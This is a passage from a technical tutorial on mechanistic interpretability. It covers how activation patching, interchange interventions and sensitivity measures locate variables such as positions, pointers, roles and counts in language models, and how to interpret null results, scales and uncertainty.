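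Davies and colleagues show why a single desideratum can be misleading. They looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of x when the model calculates x + y or x − y. One desideratum required the answer to follow the counterfactual prompt when the value of x changed. With this desideratum alone, the mask selected ten late MLPs, and patching them produced the required answer 93% of the time. If these MLPs fetched x, patching them should not have affected the answer when the counterfactual prompt changed only the operation. But the answer stayed the same only 11% of the time, so they probably carried the finished result instead.

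Davies and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that changing the operation should have no effect. The new mask had nine attention heads and one MLP, and it met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. It also worked for multiplication, which was not used in training. These figures count only the first digit of each answer, on 90 test examples. Still, they show that a test for a variable should include a change that the group should not respond to.

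Prakash and colleagues used three desiderata to test for the object, the label and the position. In the clean prompt of a shortened, three-box version, Box X holds the document, Box Y the pot and Box Z the cross, in that order. The question is about Box X, so the right answer is "document". In the counterfactual prompts, Box A holds the book, Box B the cup and Box C the computer.

| Variable | End of the counterfactual prompt | Answer if the group carries the variable | Reason |
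|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B contains the | cup | The object itself moves into the clean run |
| Label | Box Y contains the | pot | The pot is in Box Y in the clean prompt |
| Position | Box C contains the | cross | Box C and the cross both come third |

The position test is especially clear because "cross" is wrong for the clean prompt and absent from the counterfactual prompt. Patching a group that carried the object would produce "computer" instead. For each group, Prakash and colleagues trained a separate mask for each variable on 1,000 examples. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and repeated this test ten times with different samples.

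| Group | Heads before and after pruning | Main variable | Heads selected for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 40 | Object | 40 |
| B | 10, 7 | Position | 5 |
| C | 25, 20 | Position | 14 |
| D | 5, 5 | None of the three | – |

So the model appears to find the position of the right clause, pass this position to the last word, and only then fetch the object. The test didn't detect the label being passed along this route.

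The position signal is real but fairly weak. In further tests on the selected heads of group B, the model gave the predicted object at most 38% of the time, against 14% for random guessing among seven objects. Adding irrelevant text at the start or end of the counterfactual prompt gave 34% to 35%. Adding another object and box at the start reduced the figure to 25%, as expected if the heads count such clauses from the beginning. Changing "is in" to "is not in" reduced it to 18%, so the signal also depends on how the text links the object to the box.

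### The same groups after fine-tuning

Prakash and colleagues also tested three versions of Llama-7B that had received further training: Vicuna-7B on user conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems. Goat was trained with LoRA, which adjusts the weights through small added matrices, and FLoat was trained without it. The table gives the accuracy of each full model and of the 72 heads found in Llama, with no adjustment.

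| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

In all three, patching the heads selected in Llama gave the same pattern, with object information in group A and position information in groups B and C. A new search in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads each. Each contains only 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, although Prakash and colleagues describe them as approximate supersets of it. The kind of information each group carries therefore seems to have changed less during fine-tuning than the exact list of heads.

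To locate the improvement, they ran Llama and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and patched activity from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Patching group A alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This is not very surprising, because group A's outputs already contain the answer. Patching group B also raised accuracy substantially. This is better evidence that fine-tuning improved an earlier step, because group B's heads pass on a position rather than the object.

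### When position is not enough

Later work found that position is only part of the explanation. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists of up to 20 linked items. Suppose the clean prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the counterfactual prompt is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They patched the whole residual stream at the last token, in a layer where the model has found out which item to fetch but has not yet fetched it. Three hypotheses then predict three different answers:

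- If the signal is a position, the answer should be "jam", because the question was about the second person.
- If the signal is the name in the question, the answer should be "ale", because Ann loves ale in the clean prompt.
- If the signal is a pointer to the answer word, the answer should be "pie".

In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, position almost entirely determined the answer for items at the start or end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the name and the pointer mattered more. A formula combining all three signals predicted the model's output probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating every item as equally likely.

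Because "pie" is also the right answer to the counterfactual prompt, the patch might have moved the finished answer rather than a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the counterfactual answer to "cod", a word that does not occur in the clean prompt. A pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to there, whereas a finished answer would still make the model produce "cod". The model did not answer "cod", which supports the pointer explanation. It did answer "cod" when they patched one layer later, so the model could produce a word that was absent from its prompt.

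The three desiderata in the box study could not have detected such a pointer. The counterfactual object never appeared in the clean prompt, so a pointer to it would have failed in the same way. The box prompts also put the object before the label, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely on the pointer when the prompt uses that order. Groups B and C may well carry both a pointer and a position.

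### Boxes whose contents change

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, added instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", and worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B. They found a circuit with the same four stages for objects added by a "put" instruction. This circuit and the one for the original description had a fair number of heads in common in groups A and B, but few in groups C and D. Still, patching group D's activity between the two circuits preserved the answers better than patching any other group, so different heads seem to do a similar job in that group.

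For removal, the model instead attaches a signal to the removed object that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not only for the box named in the instruction. The original dataset could not show this because each object occurred only once, so removing it from its box and removing it from every box always gave the same answer.

Tang and colleagues wrote new prompts that separate the two variables. In one, the hat is in Box 3, the instruction is "Remove the hat from Box 0", and the question is about Box 3. In such cases, CodeLlama wrongly left the object out of its answer 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. When an object was first removed and then put into another box, the error rate was 62% for CodeLlama and 1% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

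The removal signal also shows that a model can contain information it does not use. A probe on activity at the object's name could detect whether the object had been removed, and a probe on activity at the box number was even more accurate. Erasing the signal at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not.

### Rules and tokens

The variable can also be more abstract than a name or a position. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B sequences of random tokens that followed one of two rules. Under ABA, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two complete examples and an unfinished third, which the model completed correctly 95% of the time.

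They propose that three types of attention head solve the task in successive stages. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers convert each token into its role, A or B. Symbolic induction heads in the middle layers use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next. Retrieval heads in late layers find the token with that role in the unfinished example. A test of this account has to distinguish a head that carries the role from one that carries the token, so Yang and colleagues built two contrasts. With ordinary words in place of random tokens, they look like this:

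| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, ABA | cat dog cat, sun pen sun | key map | key |
| Role contrast, ABB | dog cat cat, pen sun sun | map key | key |
| Token contrast, ABA | cat dog cat, sun pen sun | map key | map |

In the role contrast, both prompts have the same right answer, but "key" has role A in one and role B in the other. Patching a head that carries the token should change nothing. Patching a head that carries the role should make the model look for the B token in the clean prompt and answer "map", which is wrong for both prompts. In the token contrast, the rule stays the same, so patching a head that carries the role should change nothing, while patching a head that carries the token should produce "map".

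The score is the change in a logit difference:

s = (f(c*)[y*] − f(c*)[y]) − (f(c)[y*] − f(c)[y])

Here f(c)[y] is the logit of answer y in the clean run and f(c*)[y] is its logit after the patch. The right answer y is "key" and the predicted answer y* is "map". If "key" leads by 4 before the patch and "map" leads by 1 afterwards, the score is 1 − (−4) = 5. Yang and colleagues averaged the score over both rules and over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

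The role contrast had large effects in early layers at the last token of each complete example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The token contrast had its effects in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. These locations match the order of the three proposed stages. The heads also attended where the account predicts. For example, retrieval heads attended to the first token of the unfinished example under ABA and to the second under ABB.

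Yang and colleagues then ablated the heads of each type in order of their scores, on 20 new prompts. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they instead replaced each head in this sequence with the lowest-scoring head in the same layer, they had to ablate almost all heads to get the same result. This comparison is easier to pass than one with random heads, because they chose control heads that seemed to do nothing.

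The evidence for abstraction has two limits. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were similar mainly when the role was the same, but also somewhat when the token was the same, so they are not fully abstract. The two rules also don't separate role from position, because role A always belongs to the first token of an example and role B to the second. A head that passes on "repeat the second token" would therefore give the same results as one that passes on "repeat B". Yang and colleagues suggest that the early heads build the role from relative position.

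### Is this a double dissociation?

Yang and colleagues write that the two contrasts allow a double dissociation. In the strict sense, this term from neuropsychology means that damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. A double dissociation is stronger evidence for separate functions than a single one, which may occur only because one ability is more fragile than the other.

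The ablations don't show this pattern. All three types of head were needed for the same task, the only outcome measured was the probability of the right answer, and every ablation destroyed performance. A strict test would need two outcomes. For instance, ablating the symbolic induction heads should make the model choose the wrong role but still copy a token from the unfinished example, while ablating the retrieval heads should stop the copying and leave the choice of role intact.

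The patching results come closer. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads respond to the role contrast and retrieval heads to the token contrast, and the two scores are largely unrelated across heads. But the published plots set negative scores to zero, so a head with the opposite effect looks like one with no effect. With only 20 prompts and no reported uncertainty, a small effect could also be missed.

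The comparison is uninformative for the symbol abstraction heads. These heads act in the complete examples, which are identical in the two prompts of the token contrast. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so patching there could not have had any effect. The results therefore support a double dissociation between the effects of patching middle and late heads, though not one in the strict sense, and provide little evidence about the early heads.

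### Interchange interventions

All these experiments are interchange interventions, the test used in the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers. The general theory, causal abstraction, starts with a simple causal model of the task, whose variables might be "position of the queried box" and "object at that position". An alignment assigns each variable to a part of the network. The causal model describes the network well if intervening on a variable has the same result as making the same intervention on its assigned part of the network.

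Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, state the condition as

τ(II(L, s, π)(b)) = II(H, τ(s), X)(τ(b))

L is the network, H is the causal model and X is one of the causal model's variables. π is the part of the network assigned to X, and τ translates the network's states into values of the causal model's variables. II is an interchange intervention, which runs a model on input b with one part set to the value it takes on input s. The left side is the patched network's translated answer, and the right side is the causal model's answer after the same exchange. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two sides agree.

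A variable may correspond to a combination of component outputs rather than to whole components. Suppose two heads each output one number, and later layers get the variable only from the sum. The outputs are 1 and 3 on the clean prompt, and 6 and 4 on the counterfactual prompt. Patching the first head alone gives a sum of 9 instead of the counterfactual value of 10. Patching both heads gives 10, but it also changes the difference between them from −2 to 2, and this difference may carry another variable. Setting the outputs to 4 and 6 gives a sum of 10 and keeps the difference at −2.

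Distributed alignment search finds such combinations automatically. It joins the activations into one vector h and learns a rotation R, after which the variable should occupy a few coordinates. The patched vector is

h_new = Rᵀ(P R h_s + (I − P) R h_b)

where P selects those coordinates, I is the identity matrix, h_s comes from the counterfactual prompt and h_b from the clean prompt. The network's weights stay fixed. Only the rotation changes during training, until the network's answers after the exchange match those of the causal model.

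Tang and colleagues used a related method to test whether the circuits for described and added objects send position signals in the same form. They learned a mask over directions in the residual stream at the last token, where the outputs of many heads add up. Directions selected for described objects transferred the position of added objects just as well, and vice versa. Two partly different sets of heads therefore seem to share one subspace, which comparing the heads alone would not have shown.

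*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes a drawback of this flexibility: a successful test establishes less under some choices of alignment. A single average can also hide the inputs on which the causal model fails. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" and found a place in the network whose activity matched the final result with an accuracy of 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into sets so that almost every pair within a set passed the test. In the main set, "A and B" was nearly always false, so the final result nearly always equalled C. The activity tracked C but appeared to track the final result because the two variables usually agreed.

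With ten linked items in Gemma-2-2B, the same sorting showed that the position hypothesis worked for the first three items and the last, but not for the six in between. For a subspace meant to hold the language spoken in a city, accuracy was 14.3% overall, but about 98% within pairs of English-speaking cities and within pairs of Spanish-speaking cities. The high figures are little evidence that it holds language, because swapping in the same language should change nothing, so a subspace with no information about language would pass too.

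### What a null result means

When a patch fails to produce the predicted answer (a null result), the researcher can conclude that the group does not carry the variable only if the test could have detected it. The variable must differ between the two prompts at the place where the researcher patches, which it did not for the early heads in the token contrast. The rest of the model must also be able to use the patched signal. The pointer to "cod" had no effect because the clean prompt contained nothing for it to point to. A positive control, such as the patch one layer later that did produce "cod", helps here.

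If two variables always change together, a positive result can't be attributed to either of them, and a null result is evidence against both unless their effects cancel. If the variables differ in only a few prompts, an average over all prompts mostly reflects prompts that can't distinguish them. Researchers can avoid these problems by building prompts in which the variables disagree, as Tang and colleagues did for removal, and reporting the results on those prompts separately.

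A test can miss a variable that a group carries if other components carry it too. If one of the four S-inhibition heads passes on a new position while the other three still pass on the old one, the answer may not change. The logit difference could still shift, so it is a more sensitive measure here than the share of changed answers. Wang and colleagues patched all four heads together, which avoids this problem within the group, but the problem remains if heads outside the group carry the same signal.

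The direction of the patch matters too. If either of two groups is enough to produce the answer, patching one of them may have no effect in the clean run but a full effect in the counterfactual run. A group can therefore be sufficient on its own even if patching it has no effect in one direction.

When neither direction shows an effect, the group may still contribute jointly with others. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that a complete account would require intervening on every combination of components. This is rarely feasible, so a practical alternative is to patch the group along with the components most likely to duplicate it, such as heads with similar attention patterns or known backups.

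Group D in the box study failed all three tests, yet removing it lowered the circuit's accuracy from 0.66 to 0.46, so a group that fails every test may still matter to the task. Prakash and colleagues named the group's heads after their attention pattern because they could not establish what the heads carry. The heads may carry the link between an object and its label. None of the three tests checks for that link, because each predicts what happens when a single object, label or position moves into the clean run.

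## How do you measure how strongly a group responds to a variable?

Some task variables, such as a count or a year, take many values, so we can measure how strongly a group responds as well as whether it responds. One way is to track how the group's own contribution to the answer changes as the variable changes. Another is to intervene on the group at several values of the variable and track how the effect of the intervention changes. The two measures often agree, but either can be large when the other is zero.

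### Contribution and effect

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and the outcome is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The group's output adds some amount directly to each logit. Let c_yes(v) and c_no(v) be these amounts when the variable has the value v. The group's contribution to the outcome is c_yes(v) − c_no(v), and its change between two values v₀ and v₁ is a difference of differences:

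[c_yes(v₁) − c_no(v₁)] − [c_yes(v₀) − c_no(v₀)]

Dividing this by v₁ − v₀ gives the slope of the contribution.

To measure the effect of an intervention, let Y(v) be the outcome in the intact network and Y_abl(v) the outcome with the group ablated. The group's effect is Y(v) − Y_abl(v), and its change is also a difference of differences:

[Y(v₁) − Y_abl(v₁)] − [Y(v₀) − Y_abl(v₀)]

With more than two values, researchers can fit regressions with interaction terms instead:

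- direct contribution to a logit = a₀ + a₁v + a₂t + a₃vt
- outcome = b₀ + b₁v + b₂g + b₃vg

Here t is 1 for the logit of "yes" and 0 for the logit of "no". The variable g is 1 if the group is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The slope of the contribution is a₃. The outcome changes by b₁ per unit of v when the group is ablated and by b₁ + b₃ when it is intact, so b₃ is how much the group's effect changes per unit of v.

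As an invented example, a model reads 16 reports about a door and answers whether most of them say that it is open.

| Reports saying "open" | Outcome, group intact | Outcome, group ablated | Effect of the group | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Change | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

With 4 reports, the group adds 0.2 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no". With 12, it adds 1.4 to "yes" and −0.2 to "no". Its contribution therefore rises by 2 logits, or 0.25 per report, while its effect rises by 3 logits, or 0.375 per report. The whole network's response is 0.5 logits per report with the group and 0.125 without it. In this example, the effect changes more than the contribution because later components that receive the group's output strengthen its influence.

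The measures can also disagree completely. Suppose a group always gives the same output, and a later component passes on the number of reports only if it receives that output. The group's contribution has a slope of zero, but ablating the group stops the model from responding to the reports. Conversely, a group's contribution can rise steeply while the effect of ablating the group stays the same, if other components fully compensate for the ablation. A group may also act only through other heads, as the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small mostly do. Its direct contribution to the logits may then hardly change, and it makes more sense to measure what it adds to the inputs of those heads.

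It also matters whether the researcher sets the variable or only observes it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) defines "interaction", in one sense, as the joint effect of two interventions. "Effect modification" is a difference in the effect of one intervention across existing groups of people, for example if attending religious services affects people born in Australia and in Egypt differently. Editing a prompt and ablating heads are both interventions, so b₃ measures an interaction. If a researcher instead collects ordinary prompts and sorts them by the number of supporting reports, b₃ measures effect modification and could reflect other differences between the prompts, such as their length.

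### The greater-than circuit

An early study of a graded variable is Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. The variable is the last two digits of the start year, s, which ranged from 02 to 98. The main score is the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones:

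score = Σ p(y) over y > s − Σ p(y) over y ≤ s

The average score was 81.7%. A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without responding to the start year, so Hanna and colleagues also measured the jump in probability at the start year, p(s + 1) − p(s − 1), which averaged 6.0%.

Path patching, using counterfactual prompts in which the start year always ended in 01, yielded a circuit of seven attention heads and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The score was 72.7% when only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received the one ending in 01. It was −36.6% when the two inputs were swapped.

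The heads and the MLPs both respond to the start year, but in different ways. The heads' outputs mainly raise the logit of the start year itself, so the heads seem to pass the year on. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, and MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its indirect routes, so its direct contribution understates its importance.

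A single slope can miss a response that rises and then falls. The logit of "40" minus the logit of "20" should do this as the start year increases. Both answers are valid when the start year is 10 and neither is valid when it is 50, so the model should give "40" a clearly higher logit only in between, such as at 30. A straight line fitted across all the start years could be almost flat. Hanna and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting each component's contribution to every end year for every start year.

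These plots also show that a component can contribute to the answer without responding much to the variable. The fourth most important neuron in MLP 10 raises the logits of late years whatever the start year is. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by patching from the 01 prompts, so this neuron's activity presumably differs between 01 and the other years. The year 01 seems unusual, since attention from the circuit's heads to the start year varies nonlinearly with the year and is rather low at 01. Patching from 01 may therefore change how strongly the heads pick up the year as well as which year they pick up.

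A group's activity can also respond to a variable without the model depending on that response. As the start year increases, the outputs of the relevant heads fall in order along a curve, like a number line. But removing all linearly readable information about the year from these outputs only reduced the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

### Counting symbols

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, wanted a graded variable they could change without changing the wording. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 As. Each prompt then asked the model to choose between "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The outcome is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", and the count effect Δ is the average outcome with 150 Bs minus the average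 with 50 Bs.

They used four orderings: all Bs first, all Cs first, alternating symbols with the surplus at the end, and random order. For each ordering, they looked for a small set of heads that carries the count effect to the end of the prompt, by intervening in two ways on the heads' outputs at the last token.

The first intervention ablates the heads by setting their outputs to zero. If Δ_abl is the count effect that remains, the removal score is

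removal = 1 − |Δ_abl| / |Δ|

The other intervention replaces the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. Γ is how far this moves the outcome in the expected direction, and the match score is

match = 1 − |Δ − Γ| / |Δ|

Li and colleagues calculate the match score once for patches from high to low counts and once for the reverse, and average the results. The joint score gives equal weight to removal and match:

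joint score = ½ removal + ½ average match

In the example with the door, ablation reduces the change in the outcome from 4 to 1, so the removal score is 0.75. This is the difference of differences, 3, divided by the total change, 4. Because the scores use absolute values, overshooting lowers them. If ablation had turned the change of 4 into −1, the difference of differences would be 5, but the removal score would still be 0.75. Patches that move the outcome by 3 or by 5 both have a match score of 0.75.

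Either score can mislead on its own, so it is safer to use both. If a group's output is constant but other components need it, its removal score could be high, but its match score would be zero. If other components can take over when a group is removed, its removal score could be low even though patching it changes the answer.

The search first ranks all heads by how much their direct contribution changes with the count. It keeps the top 192, tests each separately with both interventions, and keeps the 48 with the best joint scores. It then builds a set of at most 12 heads, at each step adding the head that most improves the joint score of the whole set, so it takes account of interactions between heads.

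| Ordering | Count effect (logits) | Heads | Removal | Match | Reduction in slope | Removal, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.239 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.880 | 0.020 |
| Cs first | 1.965 | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.646 | 0.043 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.061 |
| Random | 3.184 | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.845 | 0.069 |

Ablating the selected heads removed 65.5% to 91.6% of the count effect, while ablating random heads from the same layers removed 2% to 7%. Li and colleagues used one batch of prompts to choose the heads and another to test them. But in every ordering except the random one, only one prompt exists for each count, so the two batches were identical and no confidence interval over prompts can be computed.

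A better check is to keep the heads fixed and vary the number of Bs from 0 to 200 in steps of 10. The outcome rose with the count, and a straight line explained 91% to 95% of the variation. Ablating the heads reduced the slope of this line by 64.6% to 89.6%, calculated from the regression coefficients as 1 − |b₁| / |b₁ + b₃|. On three pairs of counts that the search had not used, the same heads had average removal scores of 0.61 to 0.84.

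Li and colleagues also tested how closely contribution and effect agree. For 500 sampled sets of heads per ordering, they compared the change in the heads' summed direct contributions with the reduction in the count effect after ablation, and found correlations between 0.84 and 0.92. Choosing the heads with the largest changes in contribution, without any interventions, gave slightly higher removal scores than the joint search in all four orderings. But it gave lower match scores, for example 0.716 instead of 0.823 in random order. Contributions are therefore a good guide to which heads matter here, though a high correlation doesn't mean that they predict the size of the effect.

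Sensitivity also depends on the chosen outcome. When Li and colleagues measured the preference for "cat" over "dog" instead, the heads chosen for "various" and "successful" removed only 38% of the count effect, compared with 64% for newly chosen heads. When they tested the original heads on 256 random word pairs in each ordering, only 6% of the tests reached both a removal score of 0.85 and a match score of 0.70.

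### Count, order or position?

The model responds to the order of the Bs and Cs as well as the number of Bs. Moving the Bs from before the Cs to after them raised the outcome by 1.468 logits with 150 Bs and lowered it by 0.258 with 50. In four further comparisons with equal counts, order changed the outcome by 0.321 to 1.846 logits. Li and colleagues also searched for the heads responsible for these four changes.

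Changing the count also changes which symbol stands at which position, so the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two. A head that takes in information only from position 100 would seem to respond to the count, because the symbol there changes from C to B when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150, whether the Bs or the Cs come first. Random order doesn't solve the problem, since position 100 then holds a B in 25% of prompts with the low count and 75% with the high count.

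However, the count effect cannot come from each B adding a fixed amount that depends only on its position. Raising the count from 50 to 150 changes the same symbols, those at positions 51 to 150, whether the Bs or the Cs come first, so fixed amounts would produce the same count effect in both orderings. But the effect is eight times larger when the Cs come first. The effect of a B must therefore depend on the other symbols, perhaps on the length of the block it belongs to or on which symbol comes last before the As.

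Any experiment that changes the count must also change a symbol somewhere, but researchers can add the same number of Bs at many different sets of positions. If the outcome and the group's contribution change by about the same amount each time, the group responds to the count. The order effects suggest that this model would fail such a test.

Heads chosen for one ordering did not reliably work for another. When Li and colleagues compared sets of eight heads, the match scores in the new ordering ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A score of 0 means the patch left the mismatch the same size, and −0.84 means the patch made it 84% larger. A negative score doesn't distinguish between a patch that moved the outcome in the wrong direction and one that moved it too far in the right direction.

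### From symbols to written reports

Li and colleagues also tested whether heads chosen on symbols matter for a task with correct answers. The model read 16 short reports about an item that is in one of two states, such as open or closed, and had to say whether more reports supported one state than the other. It received each question in both directions. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both support "open", and the reports mixed such sentences so that each state's name occurred eight times and the model couldn't find the answer by counting names.

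When 4 or 12 reports supported the first state, the model answered 77.2% of questions correctly. It got both directions right for only 60.4% of the sets of reports. Li and colleagues then ablated eight heads they had chosen using only symbol prompts, with "yes" and "no" as the possible answers. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for eight heads chosen using written reports.

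The heads found with the symbol prompts thus matter for the written task, but perhaps not because they process evidence. Both tasks have the same two answers, so the heads might just help the model choose between "yes" and "no". To distinguish these explanations, one could repeat the test with different answer words in the two tasks, or check whether the same heads matter for yes-or-no questions that don't involve comparing evidence.

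### Logits, probabilities and accuracy

A change in a group's effect can appear or disappear when we switch from logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on where it starts. Suppose there are only two possible answers and a group has these effects:

| Value of the variable | Logit difference, without → with the group | Effect | Probability, without → with the group | Effect |
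|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 → 2 | 2 | 50.0% → 88.1% | 38.1 points |
| High | 4 → 7 | 3 | 98.2% → 99.9% | 1.7 points |

The group's effect is larger at the high value when measured in logits, but much smaller when measured in probabilities. The probability is already near its ceiling, so even a large increase in the logit difference hardly changes it. Probabilities are often this close to the ceiling. In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small's average logit difference corresponds to a 97% probability for the correct name if we consider only the two names.

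Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that if two variables both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on an additive scale, a multiplicative scale or both. So any claim that a group's effect doesn't depend on a variable has to specify the scale. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with developmental disorders, adds that even the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale, except when the effect changes sign. The door example is an exception because the group lowers the outcome with 4 reports and raises it with 12, and this is still true when the outcome is measured as a probability.

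Logits are usually better than probabilities for measuring a group's sensitivity, because the components' contributions to logits roughly add up. The choice can affect which parts of a model seem important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL and found that the subject's last token stood out by a factor of 4.33 when they measured probability, but only 1.22 when they measured logit difference. Logits can level off too, for example when a head's attention is saturated.

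Accuracy has a floor at chance, here 50%, as well as a ceiling. On the written reports, Pythia-410M was right 86.1% of the time when 0 or 16 reports supported the first state, but only 64.6% of the time when 6 or 10 did. An ablation that reduced the model to guessing would lower accuracy by 36.1 points in the first case and 14.6 in the second. The group would seem more important when the evidence is clear, even though the ablation destroyed the ability completely in both cases.

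The range of a score can also change with the variable. In the greater-than task, a model that gave all 100 possible endings the same probability would score 78% for a start year of 10, because most endings are valid, and −82% for a start year of 90. An ablation that only flattened the probabilities would therefore lower the score far more for late years. Researchers can detect this by calculating what a uniform or random response would score at each value of the variable.

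### Dividing by a small effect

Researchers often divide a group's effect by the total effect to get its share of the behaviour. This share is unstable when the total is small. For example, an error of 0.1 logits in the remaining count effect changes the removal score by up to 0.42 when the Bs come first, but by only 0.03 in random order. A high share of a small total may also be a small effect. The single head selected for the prompts with Bs first removed 91% of the count effect, or about 0.22 logits. The 12 heads selected for the prompts with Cs first removed only 66%, but this was a larger effect of 1.29 logits.

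This also affects the scores for transfer between orderings. In the original experiments, heads chosen in random order had a match score of −0.91 on prompts with Bs first and 0.43 on prompts with Cs first. Despite its lower score, the patch came closer to the expected outcome on prompts with Bs first, where the remaining mismatch was about 0.46 logits, compared with 1.12 on prompts with Cs first.

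The problem gets worse if researchers calculate a share for each prompt and then average the shares. Suppose the total effect is 4 logits on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a patch restores 2 and 0.2. The shares are 50% and 200%, which average 125%, although the patch restored only 2.2 of 4.1 logits overall, or 54%. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages shares this way, but its total effects average 10 to 13 logits, so small denominators should be less of a concern.

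*Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) avoids division by counting how often the patched model still ranks the right text above a wrong one. This keeps the score between 0 and 1 but doesn't show how large the effect is. Another solution is to report the logits themselves, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) does for a control in which the clean and counterfactual outcomes are nearly identical.

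Dividing by the variable can distort a slope in a similar way. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ablates heads in a model that counts items in a long text, and divides the change in the model's answer by the true count. If an ablation always shifted the answer by two, the measured effect would fall from 20% at a true count of 10 to 2% at a true count of 100.

The most informative way to report a group's sensitivity is to give the average outcome in logits at each value of the variable, with and without the intervention. Readers can then calculate the slopes, the difference of differences and any share from these averages, and can see when a share is calculated from a small total.

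## How certain is a measured sensitivity?

A measured sensitivity is an average over the prompts a researcher used, and other prompts would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value, which is the average over the larger population the prompts came from. Interpreting an interval therefore requires knowing what that population is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) recommends that evaluators state which inputs and interventions a claim covers, because the result can change with either.

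### What counts as an independent observation?

The number of prompts usually overstates the amount of evidence. Researchers often produce a thousand prompts by putting different names into a few sentence templates, and a group may respond strongly in one template and weakly in another for reasons unrelated to the names. If each template has m prompts, and results within a template have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth about

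n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 prompts from ten templates and a correlation of 0.1, this is about 92. Adding more names to the same ten templates could never raise it above 100.

Very large test sets can have the same problem. In an extension of their test with written reports, Li and colleagues asked each of three models 27,648 questions, but the questions covered only eight pairs of opposite states, such as "safe" and "unsafe", in three sets of wordings. For each set of wordings, they therefore resampled the pairs first and then the reports within each pair.

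Rerunning the same prompt adds no information about other prompts. In three of Li and colleagues' four orderings of symbols, the 96 prompts are copies of one prompt, so a bootstrap over them would give an interval of zero width.

A claim about layers has to be tested on a sample of layers. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, moves information about a passage's language to the point in the prompt where it has to answer a question. Patching had suggested that attention in layer 39 was involved. Mazaheri then used 200 passages to measure whether heads attend more to the passage when the question depends on its language, testing 24 heads in layer 39 and 24 in each of three other layers. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 94 of the 96 heads showed a significant change.

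So almost every head responds to the type of question, including those in the other layers, but we can infer little from this about whether layer 39 is special. The median change in layer 39 was 1.90 times the median in the other layers, while its largest change was only 1.16 times theirs. Mazaheri gives no p-value for this comparison because it involves only four layers. If the layers differed only by chance, layer 39 would rank first one time in four. Testing more passages would make the figure for each head more precise, but the comparison would still involve only four layers.

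### A bootstrap that keeps related prompts together

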